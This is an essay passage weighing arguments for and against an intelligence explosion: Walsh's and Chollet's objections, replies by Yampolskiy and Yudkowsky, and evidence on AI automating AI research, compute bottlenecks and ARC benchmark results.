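The reply restates step 2 of Good's argument and succeeds against the general form of Walsh's. Designing learning algorithms is itself a task, so a machine could learn to do it. Deep Speech 2 did not improve deep learning, because Baidu had trained it on speech. Walsh's observation was accurate for the systems of 2016, but it might not hold for later ones.

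### AI systems that work on AI

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better algorithms in a loop:

1. Gemini language models propose changes to a computer program.
2. Automatic tests run each new version and score it.
3. A database stores the versions, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which of them go into the next prompts.

Google applied AlphaEvolve to the training of the Gemini models it runs on. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Speeding up such operations used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

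So an AI system had improved the process that produces its successors, but only slightly. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1%. Walsh could also object that this is only a faster dog, since the model learns the same things in the same way, a little sooner. Another of AlphaEvolve's results is harder to dismiss. Starting from a bare skeleton of code, the system designed much of a new optimization procedure, including the rule for adjusting the numbers and the measure of error. That procedure found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, beating a record from 1969. Here a machine improved a method of learning, though on a small scale and on a problem where a computer could check every answer.

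Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has more recent figures. The company asks each new version of its model Claude to speed up, as much as possible, code that trains a small AI model. Claude averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The difference from AlphaEvolve's 1% probably has much to do with how much room for improvement the code had. Google's engineers had already spent years on Gemini's training, while a small test program may still be very inefficient.

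Anthropic also asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

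In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. One Claude model was therefore grading another, and knowing who led a task is little indication of how much it mattered to the next model.

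Even allowing generously for this, Walsh's observation no longer holds. AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of improving AI systems, which they can do because their makers trained them to program and run experiments. People still choose most of the goals, and Anthropic reports that Claude is much worse at judging which problems are worth pursuing than at carrying out experiments.

### Why automated research need not run away

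If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. Anthropic expects something similar with code, where review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review it as quickly as Claude writes it. Experiments also need computing power, however little human time they take.

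AI can also speed up research without causing runaway progress. As in Naam's model, progress slows if the difficulty of the remaining problems grows faster than AI speeds up the research. Anthropic's 26% figure measures who does the work, so it cannot show whether this is happening.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Mowshowitz's November summary of its findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. These findings count against Walsh more than any of Yampolskiy's replies do. But outsiders can check little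 of them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

Walsh's quibble about scales applies here too. The public part of the estimate relies heavily on an index of AI test scores, and gaining points twice as fast need not mean that intelligence is growing twice as fast. We also can't infer from two rates of progress that a third will be higher. Anthropic itself describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable". It thinks its curves are unlikely to flatten, but says they might if chips and energy run short or if more computing power and data don't produce good research judgment.

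Some people say the singularity has begun anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark 2026, in *Import AI 477*), citing AI's work at the frontier of science. University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) had rejected Altman's similar claim in July, using Vinge's definition, which requires machines to improve themselves. Clark's evidence would not satisfy Walsh's definition either, since a machine can do excellent science without redesigning itself.

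### Diminishing returns and limits

Walsh's fourth argument is close to Naam's. AI projects often make easy gains at first and then struggle, which he thought helped explain why early AI researchers were too optimistic. Like Chalmers, he gave an example in which each gain is half the one before, and in his version the system never more than doubles its original intelligence.

That figure assumes a first gain of 50%, so the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which approaches 2. If the first redesign made the machine eleven times as intelligent, a gain of 10, the total would approach 21 with the same halving. Walsh cited Allen's complexity brake as a second way for returns to diminish.

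Yampolskiy answered with the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on. Its terms shrink towards zero, yet the sum grows without limit, so diminishing gains do not imply a ceiling. But the series doesn't support an explosion, because its sum grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term were a generation of AI, new generations would have to arrive at an enormous and ever-increasing rate for intelligence to grow even exponentially.

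He also suggested that a better AI might make more important discoveries, and he thought it "just as possible" that returns would not diminish, but he had no measurements for this. The estimates of r described above are better evidence than either man's series, and they fall on both sides of 1.

Walsh argued that intelligence may have limits. He cited two physical limits, the speed of light and the uncertainty of quantum measurements, and suspected that complex systems have limits of their own. His example was Dunbar's number, an estimate from primate brain sizes that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, and little reason to think it is far below.

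Yampolskiy answered that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice, and on this point his argument is stronger than Walsh's. Growth can be explosive for a long time before it reaches a limit, so Walsh would need to show that the limit is low. A correlation between the brains and social groups of primates is almost no evidence of where the limit lies for machines. Yampolskiy weakened his case by adding that the constants of physics might change faster than intelligence improves.

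### Computational complexity

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential growth in computing power helps little. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle a problem only one unit larger. Other problems are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case. Walsh expected AI to run into many such obstacles.

Walsh himself raised the main objection to his argument from computational complexity, and Gwern makes the same objection to Naam. Complexity theory is mostly about worst cases, while much of AI relies on heuristics, practical methods that usually work. But Walsh maintained that heuristics also have fundamental limits, and that a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately".

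An AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, has since strengthened that point. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*. It implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing so would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and guaranteeing any more for every network is now known to be NP-hard. In August, an OpenAI model had also shown how hard it is to approximate the Closest Vector Problem, the problem of finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, as Aaronson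 (2026) reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*.

These theorems concern guarantees that cover every possible case. Nobody has shown that designing a better AI requires solving the hard cases. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, but an AI still found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Yampolskiy was right, then, that a superintelligence need not solve undecidable problems, and that many solvable problems remain. He also suggested that quantum computers or "hypercomputation" would avoid most of the limits, but this argument is much weaker. Quantum computers cannot decide undecidable problems, nobody knows how to use them to solve NP-hard problems quickly, and nobody has built a hypercomputer.

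### Walsh's later statements

In *2062* Walsh became more cautious about dates. He wrote that computers would need at least half a century, and perhaps a century or more, to match people, because several breakthroughs were still needed. He repeated that nobody had built a self-improving machine and said it was "not certain that we ever will".

Walsh has continued to speak publicly about the singularity. In August 2025 he discussed it and the future of AI at Newington College, a Sydney school (Nikolic 2025, *The AI Singularity with Toby Walsh*). At the Sydney Writers' Festival he called AI "perhaps the next step in our evolution" (UNSW BusinessThink, *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*), which suggests that he doesn't expect machines to stay below the human level.

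By 2026 Walsh was warning about weak regulation and harm that had already happened. In February he told Australia's National Press Club that the country was ill-prepared for artificial general intelligence (Blair, 2026, *Top AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for Future Challenges*). Medianet's (2026) announcement of the speech focuses on chatbots and mental health, including the suicide of a 16-year-old American after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Walsh argued that OpenAI had known many vulnerable people were using the product and should have strengthened its safeguards. He had similarly ended his 2016 paper by urging governments and the public to start planning for AI's effects on work and war, whether or not a singularity ever came.

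## François Chollet (2017): intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, argued that a brain has no intelligence apart from the body, culture and problems around it, so improving the brain alone will not get far. He thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as something a machine could have more or less of, as Allen, Naam and Walsh all did when they argued about how fast it would grow. His essay appeared in November 2017 and circulated under two titles, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. "Implausibility" is the better word, because most of his evidence is about how people and institutions have performed so far, which can't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

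Yudkowsky replied on 6 December, almost passage by passage, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) Three days later the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with more of the essay. Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence exists only in a particular situation, and there is no fully general kind.
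2. Surroundings limit what people achieve more than their brains do.
3. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions.
4. No single brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Civilization may do so, but the resulting AI will be no more able to do it alone than a person is.
5. Self-improving systems already exist, and they progress at a roughly linear pace because something always holds them back.

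Chollet concluded that AI will help civilization build better AI, as earlier tools did, without any sudden change of pace.

### No free lunch

Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no general intelligence. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance if one averages its results over all possible problems. For example, four coin tosses have sixteen possible sequences, and two of them begin with three heads: HHHH and HHHT. If all sequences are equally likely, then after three heads the fourth toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails, and the same is true of the next toss after a thousand heads.

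Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. His example was Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next coin toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred tosses, and the rule would work just as well if the figure were 7%. On a fair coin, it predicts almost as well as assuming 50% from the start. A person is more general still, and soon notices that HTHTHT alternates, a pattern Laplace's rule can't detect. So in a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and the no free lunch theorem gives no reason to think that humans are the most general learners possible.

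Chollet also argued, more modestly, that any mind needs a suitable body and upbringing. He doubted that a newborn human brain would cope in an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire human language or behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, although evolution did not prepare them for either. He thought feral children show that a human brain needs some input from other people, but not that a machine would need as much input or as much time.

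Progress in language models since then suggests that both men were partly right. The models get much of their ability from training on the written record of human culture, as Chollet would expect, but that training takes only months.

### Patent clerks and chimpanzees

Chollet argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and "take over the world", but they mostly live ordinary lives. An equally gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet repeated the point in a later interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He said Einstein's success came from "a meeting of a genius with a big problem", and that without the problem Einstein might have remained a patent clerk.

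Barak sided with Chollet on this point. He argued that some individuals have changed history, but rarely through intelligence alone, and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy who spent much of his adult life in obscurity.

Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little for the comparison to show much. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows what a large difference can do. No chimpanzee, however clever, has built a rocket, but that doesn't mean humans couldn't.

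The comparison shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference that surroundings alone cannot explain. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the animals never learned to hold a conversation. But people lived without farming or writing for most of the past 200,000 years, so the brain was not enough either, and building up a culture took a very long time. Chollet's argument requires AI to face a similar delay, which is doubtful because AI can start with a copy of the culture that people have already built. Barak, too, thought that simulating merely average humans, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery.

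### One brain and a civilization

Chollet argued that a single person cannot design an intelligence, "or else, over billions of trials, it would have already occurred". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objected that this reasoning would rule out solving any unsolved problem. Very few of the billions of people who have lived tried to design an intelligence, and nobody had a fast computer until recently.

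Yudkowsky attacked the assumption that one agent cannot outdo a civilization. People had spent centuries developing Go and recording what they learned. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together in an online forum. He argued that large groups of people combine their abilities badly, partly because speech is slow.

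AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example than it looks, because AI research is messier than Go. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Chollet's contrast between one brain and a civilization also doesn't account for Hertling's point that software can be copied. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

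Chollet did not think more brainpower would help much, because "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky called this startling. He imagined AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with ordinary access to computers. He guessed, without data, that progress might speed up only fifty-fold because experiments would still take time, but that would still be a large change.

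### Whether science advances in a straight line

Chollet drew his historical evidence from systems that already use their successes to improve further. Better manufacturing robots help to make better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. None of these systems explodes, he argued, and over time they tend to improve linearly or along an S-curve. His main example was science. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, and that mathematics was advancing little faster than in 1920, although the resources going into science had grown enormously. He made a similar claim about software, arguing that computers were only "incrementally more useful" than in 1992 even though the numbers of programmers and transistors had grown exponentially.

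This is wrong as a general rule about feedback, and investment is an odd example, since money that earns 5% a year doubles about every fourteen years. Yudkowsky pointed to world GDP, which has continued to grow exponentially because people keep finding ways around shortages. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an S-shaped curve is also compatible with an explosion if it levels off high enough.

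Chollet's claim about science is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky broadly accepted it for recent decades, though he blamed bureaucracy. Barak rejected it and said science was accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make more. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which then help physicists. Neither Barak nor Chollet had a scale for measuring discoveries, so their dispute rests largely on impressions. Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen is better evidence for Chollet's claim.

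But human brains stayed the same in all these cases. Chollet himself noted that science gets harder partly because new researchers need longer training and each masters a narrower field. Those difficulties come partly from the limits of human memory and from the need to teach every new person from scratch, while engineers can copy a trained AI in full. The history of science is therefore good evidence about what happens when more people of roughly constant ability work with better tools, but much weaker evidence about researchers who themselves improve. It is still some evidence about them because, as Thorstad argued, the easiest discoveries would be gone for an AI too.

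### When thinking cannot replace computing

In the podcast interview, Chollet said more simply that whenever someone improves one part of a system whose parts depend on each other, "there's a new bottleneck that arises". In AI research, that bottleneck is most likely to be computing power. Suppose every experiment needs one day of a researcher's thinking and one unit of computing. A laboratory with 100 of each can run 100 experiments. If AI gives it 1,000 days of thinking but no more computing, it can still run only 100. The laboratory gains only if it can use the extra thinking to replace some of the computing, for example by choosing better experiments or getting the same answer from smaller ones.

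Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, σ is roughly the percentage by which a laboratory increases its computing per researcher. Let K be computing power and L the amount of thinking, both starting at 1. A standard formula, with equal weight on each, is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

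At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K·L). The table gives the research effort that results if thinking increases and computing stays at 1.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, there is always a ceiling. Economists have estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that such a value would be enough to make a software-only explosion fizzle out. How soon that happens depends on the weights in the formula. If computing counted for 30% instead of half, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 would be about 17 rather than 5. Even a fivefold increase in research effort would be large, so limited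 computing power could prevent an explosion in Good's sense and still leave AI improving much faster than it does now.

Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58, which means thinking can replace computing rather easily. But a laboratory whose models keep growing may need ever larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing.

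The two results therefore fall at opposite ends of the table. The data, which consist of 27 yearly observations and some rough guesses, are too limited to show which is right. For instance, Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. They also show that if σ is below 1, software alone could produce an explosion only if improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better. In that case human researchers could set one off without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

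Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. The open question for them is whether small experiments can predict what will work in very large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI might get better at this, though nobody knows how much.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI needed less computing to run but learned no new tasks, the tasks left to humans would limit the pace of research. If it learned new tasks without needing less computing, a fixed stock of computers would have to cover more and more work. An explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and it occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations. But the model counts only the computing that runs the AI researchers, not what they would need for experiments and for training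 new models, so the simulations don't test the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied.

### Human institutions as a bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply a similar idea to society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform the economy, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. Chollet expected a new bottleneck whenever people removed an old one, while Kapoor and colleagues want to ease the bottlenecks, for instance by finding out whether computer simulations could do part of the testing.

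Their argument is mostly about AI's effects, and it could be true even during an intelligence explosion. A slow clinical trial delays a medicine, but it doesn't delay AI systems writing better AI software in a data centre. On self-improvement, they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, but workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. If the gap persists, AI will keep speeding up the measurable parts of research while people decide what to work on, much as Chollet expected.

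### Chollet's later definition and the ARC tests

The essay used a loose notion of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a program that masters Go after millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent.

The definition fits the essay because it measures a learner against a range of tasks rather than all possible ones. It also somewhat weakens the essay's argument, because a machine could score higher than a person, and a better machine could score higher still. But this kind of efficiency has a maximum, since no learner can reliably identify a rule from fewer examples than it takes to rule out the alternatives. That limit does not apply to speed, memory or the number of copies, so a machine near the maximum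 could still become far more powerful.

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure this ability. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but AI systems did badly on them for years. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games with no stated rules or goal.

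That is no longer so. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen's system had scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using special software from OpenAI that connected it to the games. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users still found faults in the model.

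That software greatly affects a model's score. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard setup, at a cost of $26,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With OpenAI's own setup, it scored 99.9%, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in a still earlier model. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but OpenAI's model solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long.

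These results support Chollet's view that ability depends on surroundings, because only the software around the model changed in each comparison. They support his conclusion much less, because engineers can rewrite such software quickly, and AI systems can increasingly do it for them, whereas a child's upbringing takes about twenty years.

In the essay, Chollet wrote of superhuman AI "developed collectively over centuries". By 2025 he had cut his forecast for artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn new tasks as flexibly as a person, from about ten years to about five. The shorter forecast is compatible with his view of the explosion. In 2017 he had already sketched a system that might count as general intelligence, while calling a robot apocalypse "a pure fantasy". In the later podcast interview, he still held that improving the brain alone would only expose the next bottleneck.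 But if general AI arrives within a few years, that bottleneck will have to come from computing power, experiments or institutions, because research will no longer be short of human-level minds.
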